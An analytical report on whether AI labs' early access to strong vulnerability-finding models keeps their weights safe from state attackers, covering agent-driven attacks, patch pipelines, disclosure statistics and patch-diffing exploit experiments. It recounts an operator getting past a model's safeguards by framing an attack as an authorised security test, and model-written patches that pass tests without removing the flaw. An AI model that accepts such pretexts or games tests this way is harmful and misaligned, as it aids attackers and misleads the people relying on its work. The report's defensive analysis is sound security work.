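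In one case that Google described but did not attribute to a state, attackers went from a single hacked cloud account to a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, with an AI system handling most of the scanning and troubleshooting. But according to SecurityBrief Asia, the September report described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly deploying systems in which several agents work together without close supervision.

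The most detailed public example of such a system comes from Taiwan. The Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files left over from an attack on government networks in early July. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises Dream's findings. Up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The operator got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test.

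The operator built the scaffold from two free agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. In dedicated research sessions, the agents searched public sources for techniques that fitted their target, and they corrected some of their own mistakes. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream stressed how much work this had taken, because the firm thought such a system needed careful adjustment to the task and more than "just" running a model. The free frameworks therefore still required a skilled operator, but that operator could design the system once and then use it against many targets.

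Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an attack with AI agents had taken place, but several details remain doubtful. Dream called the attack nearly autonomous, while the ministry said it combined manual work with AI agents, according to Codekeeper. The operator wrote in Chinese, but Dream could not link the attack to a state or a known group. TechRadar noted that Dream had published none of the technical traces others would need to check its findings, and that its report contradicted itself about whether the attackers had installed a backdoor.

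Dream also could not tell which model the agents used, so the case is poor evidence that a scaffold built from free software works with a weaker model, though it is good evidence that one works against real government systems. The attackers got in through two basic weaknesses in how the systems checked logins, which a frontier lab with competent security should not have.

Lee reports that another firm, TeamT5, watched state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after handing scouting and malware writing to weaker open-source models, including DeepSeek's. The increase doesn't show that the groups can succeed against harder targets, which a state would need to do to get one lab's weights. But more scouting does improve a state's odds of finding a careless supplier.

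### When the lab's own resources cancel these advantages

A frontier lab also has experts and scaffolds, and few states can match its computing power. If both sides give their models ten times as many tokens, both improve, and the side with the better model stays ahead. A state gains an advantage only from the resources that the lab fails to match.

A simple calculation shows how that can work. Suppose that a lab's systems contain k serious flaws. The lab overlooks each one with probability m, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw that the lab has overlooked with probability

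1 − (1 − ma)^k

Suppose there are 20 flaws, the lab overlooks 5 percent, and the attacker's weaker model finds 30 percent. The attacker then has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one flaw the lab missed. If the attacker doubles its model's success rate to 60 percent with more tokens and a better scaffold, the chance rises to 46 percent. The lab can bring it back to 26 percent by halving the share of flaws it overlooks to 2.5 percent.

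In this example, the attacker has to double its success rate and the lab has to halve its failures. The lab's task is likely to take more work, since the last few flaws are usually the hardest to find. However, the formula treats every flaw as equally difficult. A weaker model would also miss most of the flaws that the best model misses, so the attacker's real chances are probably lower than the formula's estimate. The attacker also usually needs several flaws in a row.

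A lab's resources and a state attacker's offset each other most closely in software that both can read, such as an open-source operating system. Both run the same kind of search on the same code, and the lab's better model gives it an advantage. That advantage is very small for flaws that small models can find, because attackers may already know about them. A lab needs to look for those flaws before its new model is ready.

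The lab more than offsets the attackers' skill when it defends its own private systems. It can give its agents access to the source code, the network plan and the engineers who wrote both, while the attacker has to work from outside. This access matters because much of the success of small models came from being shown the right code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several related advantages for defenders: they decide how their networks are built, they can watch what happens there, and the attacker has to get through every layer.

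The same paper lists advantages for attackers, who need only one success and choose when and whom to strike. These advantages matter more when a state concentrates its resources, as in the top-priority operations of RAND's highest category. A lab has to defend everything it owns every day, and its best engineers and computers are also needed to train the next model and serve customers. It may have more engineers and computers than a state but still use fewer of them to defend its weights than the state uses to steal them.

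The lab's resources help least with software it buys without being able to read the source code, and with flaws that a state already knows about. If an intelligence service found a flaw in a network device in 2023 and built a working exploit by hand, it doesn't matter that the service's best model is six months behind the lab's. The lab's lead helps only if the lab or the device's maker uses the better model to find that flaw and then closes it.

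## Turning early access into fixed software

After a model finds a flaw, people still have to confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, write a fix, test it, release it and install it on every affected machine before those machines are safer. In May 2026, six weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and fix flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

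Speeding up one step does little if the others take most of the time. If finding takes a fraction f of the total, and a model does it s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a team used to need 30 days to find a flaw and 60 days for everything else, so f is one third. A model that finds the flaw in one day cuts the total from 90 days to 61, which makes the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. Even a model that found the flaw instantly couldn't cut the total below 60 days.

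### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

| Step | What models speed up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Nearly all of the search | Choosing what to search |
| Confirm | Writing a test that triggers the flaw | Checking reports and removing duplicates |
| Rank | A first estimate of severity | Judging what matters in this particular system |
| Write the fix | A first draft | Making sure it removes the cause |
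| Test | Writing and running checks | Deciding whether the checks are enough |
| Ship | Little | Release dates and agreements on disclosure |
| Install | Little | Approving changes and restarting machines |

Models have sped up finding flaws more than any other step. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first serious flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher checked the flaw on a separate machine, and two more checked it again. By the time they had sent Mozilla a report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything without checking each item first.

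Models can also do much of the work of confirming flaws. Mozilla's scaffold has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and drops any it can't reproduce. This works best for memory errors, which make a program crash or set off an automatic checker. A missing permission check doesn't crash anything, so someone who knows what the software should allow may have to judge it. People also have to remove duplicates, because many copies of a model searching at once often find the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's total of reported flaws fell in November after it found many duplicates.

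Ranking flaws by severity is harder, and models tend to exaggerate it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A poor ranking can waste much of a head start. Suppose a lab's model finds 1,200 real flaws in a week, 100 of which could help someone reach the model's weights, and the lab's engineers can fix 200 a month. If they rank the flaws correctly, they fix those 100 in two weeks. If the model rates nearly every flaw urgent and they work in random order, about half of the 100 are still unfixed after three months.

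Models can draft a fix in minutes, but the draft may not work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recent, complicated flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. Their fixes often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, so models probably do better on routine flaws. They did not test Mythos Preview.

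Ben Asher and colleagues got better fixes by giving the model tools that check whether the original flaw is gone and whether the program still works. These tools can't catch every fix that merely passes the tests, so an engineer who knows the code still has to read each one. When Cloudflare let a model write fixes, a few closed the original flaw but quietly broke something else.

Testing limits how quickly a team can safely release a fix. Cloudflare has heard from more than one security team that now aims to have a fix running within two hours of a flaw's publication. If a full round of tests takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping tests, and Cloudflare warns that the resulting mistakes tend to be worse than the original flaw.

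Software makers can ship more fixes at once when they have to. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring had more than five times the usual number, according to Anthropic. But many companies release fixes on fixed dates, such as once a month or once a quarter, and their customers are often slow to install them. In any given month, close to 40 percent of organisations had a flaw that attackers were known to exploit and that had gone unfixed for more than 45 days, according to data from the credit-rating company Moody's described in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. Companies with more than 10,000 employees had far more of these flaws because they have more systems to look after, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*.

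### What early access did for the Glasswing firms

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured the effect of early access in the November 2026 study *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The study covers all 176,384 flaws added to the main international catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. The records include when each flaw became public, whose product it affects and, in most cases, who found it.

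Thirteen firms had early access: the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of home routers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could get Mythos Preview at any point. In a further comparison, Mosk added nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars. They published only ten flaws in the twelve months studied, so adding them hardly changed the result.

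The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed, so it doesn't matter that one group started much higher. The equation is, in simplified form,

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm term accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as how much software Microsoft makes, and the month term accounts for whatever affected all firms at once. β measures the extra growth in published flaws at firms with access, provided the number would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

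Mosk estimated β at 0.784 using the six months before and after the launch. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means about 2.2 times as many disclosures (e^0.784), or roughly 36 more per firm per month than the earlier average of 29. When Mosk set the launch date a year earlier as a check, the effect disappeared, as it should.

The increase included serious flaws, with disclosures of high-impact flaws rising to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of those a crash can reveal. Disclosed flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four to 32 per firm per month. The median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't just clearing out old reports.

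Mythos Preview probably explains only part of the doubling, however. The Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's public models either, including Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk estimated the effect of that release separately, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 60 percent. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40 percent and statistically less certain. That comparison stops in May, before disclosures rose most steeply, because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June.

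Outside researchers, who earn money by finding flaws in other companies' software, seem to have shifted their work away from Glasswing firms. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese firms. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift is real, firms without access benefited too, because researchers spent more time on their software.

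Mosk found no slowdown in fixes at the Glasswing firms and could rule out one of more than about 13 percent. This finding uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when it reports a flaw and when the maker ships a fix. Linux distributors, which pass fixes on to their users, still took a median of one day to do so after a flaw was published.

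Before they got access, though, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of these reported flaws within 90 days, and a typical fix took about 110 days. A customer waiting for such a fix would lose almost four months of its head start.

### Why attackers exploited as many flaws as before

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication, fell by about 70 percent, or by about 60 percent relative to the large firms outside China.

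However, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms also published many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. For example, if attackers exploit 6.5 of 380 published flaws, the share is 1.7 percent. If the firms publish 760 flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the share drops to 0.9 percent, even though the firms have not prevented any attacks.

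Some of this drop would happen even if attackers changed nothing. Companies often learn about a zero-day by detecting an attack that uses it, whereas a model reading code mostly finds flaws that attackers aren't using. Adding a large batch of these flaws to the total lowers the share that are zero-days.

Early access may still prevent later attacks, because attackers can't discover a flaw that a company has already removed. Mosk would expect that benefit to appear with a delay, since the zero-days that attackers used between April and September largely predated the launch. It would also be hard to detect, because the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. The data rule out a doubling in exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

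Mosk calls even the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Only 13 firms had early access. In the three-month comparison, attackers exploited just eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, against 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, also tends to appear much later.

The study has other limits. Anthropic chose firms that already had large security teams, and the Chinese firms disclose flaws under stricter national rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. The number of published flaws also doesn't show how many remain in the code or how many the firms have found but not announced. Above all, Mosk could see when a company released a fix, but not whether anyone installed it. The results therefore show that the firms found and fixed more flaws, but not that the computers running their software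 became safer.

### Mozilla's fast month and Anthropic's long queue

In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If it also fixed 20 to 30 in January, it fixed between 360 and 500 in the 14 months before April, about as many as in April alone.

One release contained fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally assumes that an attacker could exploit a serious-looking flaw with enough effort, so it spends its time finding and fixing more flaws instead of building exploits to check. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

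Anthropic's search through other people's open-source software has led to far fewer fixes. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals, as of November 2, on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
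| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without the outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. About 12 percent of all the reported flaws have been fixed.

VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks exploited flaws, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the detailed ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix, and that Anthropic had yet to report 193 real flaws. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are a subset of Anthropic's 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

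VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is. Outside reviewers haven't looked at most of those candidates, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The ledger also grew by 4,613 entries between September 8 and November 2, so many reports were probably too recent for a fix.

VulnCheck also treats the growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that it had already found itself and recorded under another entry. If someone else had already reported a flaw, Anthropic usually marks it as withdrawn.

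VulnCheck's criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger. It found only 15 additional fixes in the ledger over those two months. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws, while nine still awaited a decision. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it still lacked enough people to check its findings. The new service lets maintainers request a scan, but they have to sort through the results themselves.

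### How all these figures can be true

Mozilla fixed flaws in its own browser, using paid staff who knew the code and controlled the release process. Anthropic reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, many maintained by volunteers. VulnCheck calculated that the 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger by September came from 113 projects, an average of fewer than two per project. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

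According to Anthropic, by May maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source software. Companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's security product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to the companies working on their own code, which doesn't require volunteers or coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover flaws of different severity, but it shows that a company doesn't need an unreleased model to fix many flaws quickly.

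Mosk found that fixes were no slower, but the queue could still be long because the study's average can include only flaws that have been fixed. Flaws that wait indefinitely don't raise it. Anthropic's estimate that a serious open-source flaw took two weeks to fix has the same problem, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still open.

The study also omits some of the flaws that companies find. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while the study implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month at its 13 firms. A backlog explains part of the difference, but the two figures also cover different firms, and some flaws may never enter a public catalogue because they affect only a company's internal systems.

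By November, VulnCheck had counted 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. This fits the study and is consistent with models mostly finding flaws that attackers weren't using.

### What a lab can fix quickly

A lab fixing its own software is more like Mozilla than like a volunteer maintaining a small project. The engineers who wrote the code can assess a report and write the fix. When the lab is also the only user, it can install the fix as soon as testing is done, without agreeing on a publication date with anyone or waiting for customers to update.

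Cloudflare offers the closest published example. It ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, including software that handles customers' traffic, and on open-source projects it depends on. By late May, it had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare wrote that it fixed findings where action was needed, but it didn't say how long the fixes took. It also recommended building systems so that a company can install a fix everywhere at once, without waiting for each team. A lab whose systems can't do this loses some of the advantage of owning its code.

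Labs also keep changing their code, and each change can introduce a flaw that earlier searches couldn't have found. Mozilla plans to have models examine each change as developers add it, which would catch many mistakes before they reach users. Doing the same could help a lab more than a single large search, because the benefit continues after attackers get similar models.

A lab can also use its model to learn which defences work and then strengthen them. Security researchers had several times escaped from Firefox's protected area by altering shared templates for objects in the browser's more privileged part. Mozilla locked these templates by default instead of continuing to fix the flaws one by one. The logs of its later AI searches showed many failed attempts by models to escape this way. Such a change protects even against flaws that nobody has found yet, so the model doesn't have to find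 them all.

### Suppliers' products, configuration and firmware

A lab has much less control over products it buys, because it usually has to wait for the maker to fix them. As a paying customer it can press the maker to hurry, but in Mosk's study even the Glasswing firms typically took more than three months to fix reported flaws. Until a fix arrives, the lab can disconnect the product, limit who can reach it, or put another defence in front of it.

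Configuration mistakes are different because no supplier will send a fix. Suppose a storage system works perfectly, but an administrator has given 300 employees permission to copy the weights when only ten need it. Searching its code won't reveal the problem. A model could compare the list of permissions with what people do, and the lab could correct the list the same day. But somebody has to know who should have access, and removing a researcher's access may stop their work. The published results on flaws in code are poor evidence of how well models find configuration mistakes.

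Firmware is the software built into devices such as network cards, storage drives and the small computers that let administrators control servers remotely. Schneier and Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that models are probably weakest on software, such as older embedded systems, that differs from the popular open-source programs in their training data. They add that an attacker with expert knowledge of such a system could make up for the model's weakness. An intelligence service may have those experts, while a lab may have few people who know how a particular network card works internally.

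Installing new firmware is often disruptive too, because it usually means restarting the machine. Restarts are expensive for a lab that is training a model on thousands of machines, so the lab may delay an update that it would install on an office computer overnight.

Schneier and Lie's argument might also apply to a lab's private code, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. But Mythos Preview found many mistakes in code that Cloudflare had written for itself, which is some evidence against this. Unusual code seems to be less of an obstacle when the model has the source code and engineers who can explain it, but a lab often has neither for the firmware it buys.

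### What labs have published about their own systems

Very little is public about how labs use their models to secure their own systems. Anthropic says it has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of its infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. This is evidence that Anthropic searches software it runs, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic installs the fixes, and it doesn't cover the private code that controls access to the weights.

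Mosk lists an average of one publicly catalogued flaw a month in Anthropic's products before the launch, three a month in April and May, and 2.5 a month from June to September. For Google, the averages are 70, 267 and 671. But these are mostly flaws in software that people outside the companies use, such as Google's Chrome browser, and outsiders found many of them. The figures therefore provide almost no information about the computers that store either company's models.

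A lab has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses in those computers, so its silence doesn't mean it has done nothing. But it could publish less sensitive numbers, such as the median time from finding a serious flaw in its own code to installing the fix on every machine, and the share of serious flaws still unfixed after 90 days.

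## How published fixes help attackers with weaker models

A fix protects only the machines that have installed it. It also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. An attacker may then be able to exploit a flaw that its own model would never have found. A defender who is months ahead at finding flaws can therefore lose that lead on the day the fix appears.

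### What a fix reveals

Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 64 characters without checking the name's length. The fix adds one line that rejects longer names. By comparing the old and new versions, an attacker can see which part of the program is faulty and what input triggers the fault. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It is easiest with open-source software. When the maker keeps the source code secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which lack the names and structure that make code readable.

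A published fix shows an attacker which lines of a program to examine, so they don't have to search all of it. Fort gave similar help to the small models that recognised some of Mythos Preview's showcase flaws. *GLM-5.3*, an article on Z.ai's model, gives a rough measure of how much such hints help. One model reproduced 17.12 percent of known flaws when given the most information about them and 3.45 percent when given the least.

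The fix helps attackers less with the rest of the attack. They still have to turn the flaw into control of a machine and get past other defences, and weaker models tend to fail at these steps. People used to need weeks for this work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, so many users had time to update.

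### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much models shorten this work. They took 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model got the fix, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the component from before and after the fix. It had three attempts of up to three million tokens each and no internet access.

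The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which proved it had found the right flaw. It then had to use the flaw to run its own instructions and read a secret file. The public models took the same tests with their safeguards off.

A second experiment used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, each of which let an ordinary user gain more control over the machine. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the model worked from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices.

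| Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the Firefox flaw (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Trigger the Windows flaw (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Gain full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control through at least one. Defenders who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore delay the wrong ones.

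Neither experiment covered a whole attack. The Firefox component ran on its own, so the exploits did not have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

Opus 4.8 triggered nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer, so publishing a fix did not remove the stronger model's advantage. But an attacker can choose the easiest fix in a release. Opus 4.6 exploited only one flaw in 18. If a release contained 50 similar fixes, each with an independent 1-in-18 chance, it would build at least one exploit with probability

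1 − (17/18)^50 ≈ 94%

The chances aren't really independent, as with repeated attempts at one target, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, every extra fix gives attackers another chance, and early access to strong models produces many more fixes. Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026).

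The strongest models now do this kind of work on a much larger scale. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

By October, an open-weight model could attack the full Firefox browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. They took advantage of Mozilla's practice of adding fixes to Firefox's public code before shipping them to users.

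Ament and colleagues gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools, and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The model chose the flaws and planned the attack itself.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attack took 12 hours, and the limit was 48. Once everything was set up, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, cost more than $100,000, which a state could still easily afford.

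According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), published fixes alone were not enough for GLM-5.3 to attack the most recent versions. The model also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which it found again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. Attacks of this kind on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

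This experiment is hard to compare with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 had to compromise the whole browser, but it could choose from all the pending fixes and also use flaws it found itself. Mythos Preview had to exploit the specific flaw it was given.

According to Antipov, Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes for flaws that stronger models had discovered. Mozilla also believes that early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Both can be true, because a fix protects users who have installed it but helps attackers target those who haven't.

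### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need the finished fix. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for a web library for other developers to discuss. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw, according to Willison (2026). The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the requests matched the exact pattern of the flaw, which makes them less likely to be a coincidence, although automated scanners try common attacks on websites all the time.

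Madhavapeddy then tested how little information a model needed to write an exploit. Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute from a vague description of the flaw. The flaw let outsiders reach files they shouldn't see, and it was much simpler than the browser flaws in the two experiments. Schneier (2026) brought the case to a wider audience in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* and concluded that a rumour of a flaw can be enough to produce an exploit.

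Open-source developers usually discuss a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two. They now have less time to do this and more reports to handle. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison that the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. He said about three quarters contained something worth looking at.

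### Three intervals in one flaw

One of the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's experiment shows when users are exposed. Mozilla published the fix on February 6, 2026, and shipped it in Firefox 148 on February 24. The discovery date isn't public, but Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws over two weeks, with fixes in the same release. This example therefore assumes a discovery date of January 23, two weeks before Mozilla published the fix.

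| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to published fix | January 23 (assumed) to February 6 | 14 days |
| Published fix to exploit | February 6 | Under an hour with Mythos Preview, in the later experiment |
| Published fix to installation | February 6 to February 24 at the earliest | At least 18 days |

Before a fix is published, only someone who finds the flaw independently can use it, so a lead in models helps the defender. If attackers' models would not have found the flaw until July, publishing the fix in February reveals it to them about five months early.

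After publication, the period of exposure is

exposure = max(0, time to installation − time to exploit)

An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit is too late to use it against anyone who updates on day 18. One who needs two days has 16 days to use it, and one who needs an hour has nearly the full 18. Mozilla's update schedule could therefore become unsafe without changing. In February, few people could have used Mythos Preview to build exploits from Firefox fixes, since Anthropic's wider staff got an early version only on the day Firefox 148 came out. By October, anyone could download a model that exploited Firefox fixes within two days.

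The pattern was different for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Wiz used AI to find a serious PHP flaw on August 19 and reported it on August 24, according to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026). PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21 and released the fix on October 21, 63 days after the discovery. The timeline shows that the fix was published the same day it was released, so attackers had no fix to study during those 63 days. Website owners then had to install the update before attackers could use it to exploit the flaw.

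### Faster releases, hidden fixes and automatic updates

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, expects AI flaw-finding to favour defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do this very quickly in an emergency. Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025) reports that after a hacking competition in 2025, Mozilla shipped two fixes within 11 hours of the second demonstration. That is slightly less time than GLM-5.3's fastest attack took.

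Developers can't treat every fix as an emergency, because browsers need several days of testing. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that enters the public code just after a release could wait seven days for the next one, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove the wait between publication and release.

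Hiding a fix among other public changes is less reliable. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 recognised Mozilla's security fixes even though Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements. A model can read every change in a release far faster than a person could. Mozilla can still withhold other clues. It now keeps back the tests that check whether a flaw has returned, since these can show how to trigger it. It also restricts access to bug reports until most users have updated, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

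Mozilla also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker typically needs one flaw to run code in the part that displays pages and another to escape from it. If only one fix is public, the attacker has to find the other flaw without a published fix to study. GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw in Epoch AI's tests, so staggering the fixes won't stop every attack. But finding such flaws should get harder as Mozilla uses stronger models to remove more of them.

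Automatic updates shorten the last interval, but many still need a restart. Firefox downloads its updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts the browser. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Routers and phones often take weeks or months to be updated. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to have fewer flaws to fix, by rewriting critical parts in safer programming languages and adding protections that block whole types of exploit.

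### What a lab can do for its own systems

A lab has the most control over private software that only it uses. It never has to publish the fix, so outsiders can't compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. It can install the fix on every machine and force a restart the same day, then tell the wider staff. Until the fix is installed, it should limit who can read the report, since a short description may be enough for an attacker's model to find the flaw.

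With open-source software, a lab can use its lead to install its own fix before it reports the flaw to the maintainers, so its machines are safe before anyone else learns about the flaw. When someone else publishes a fix, the lab can have a model watch the public code, recognise the fix as attackers do, and build an updated version without waiting for the official release. For the Firefox flaw, this could have protected the lab up to 18 days sooner, though it would have been running less thoroughly tested software.

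Products from suppliers are harder to protect because the lab often gets the fix at the same time as attackers. If attackers need one or two days to build an exploit, the lab has to test and install the update within that time. If it can't, it can disconnect the product or filter out requests that would trigger the flaw. According to a reader of Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposed such filtering, along with private development and continuous releases. Filtering works only if the lab knows what a dangerous request looks like, and it may also block legitimate use.

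Employees' browsers and laptops should be easy to update, since the lab can force a restart overnight. Network devices and servers in use for training are harder to update. If the lab waits three weeks for a convenient time to restart them, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from the published fix, these machines are exposed for 19 days, even if the lab's model could have found the flaw much earlier.

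## Whether each new model renews the lead

A lab's lead with any one model lasts months, but by the time it ends the lab usually has a better model. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August 2026, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to the blogger jyn, who expects Z.ai to release an open model as good as Astra within a year. If this continues, the labs will always have a model that attackers can't yet match. Whether defenders stay ahead then depends on how many of each model's findings they fix before attackers reach the same level.

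### A simple calculation

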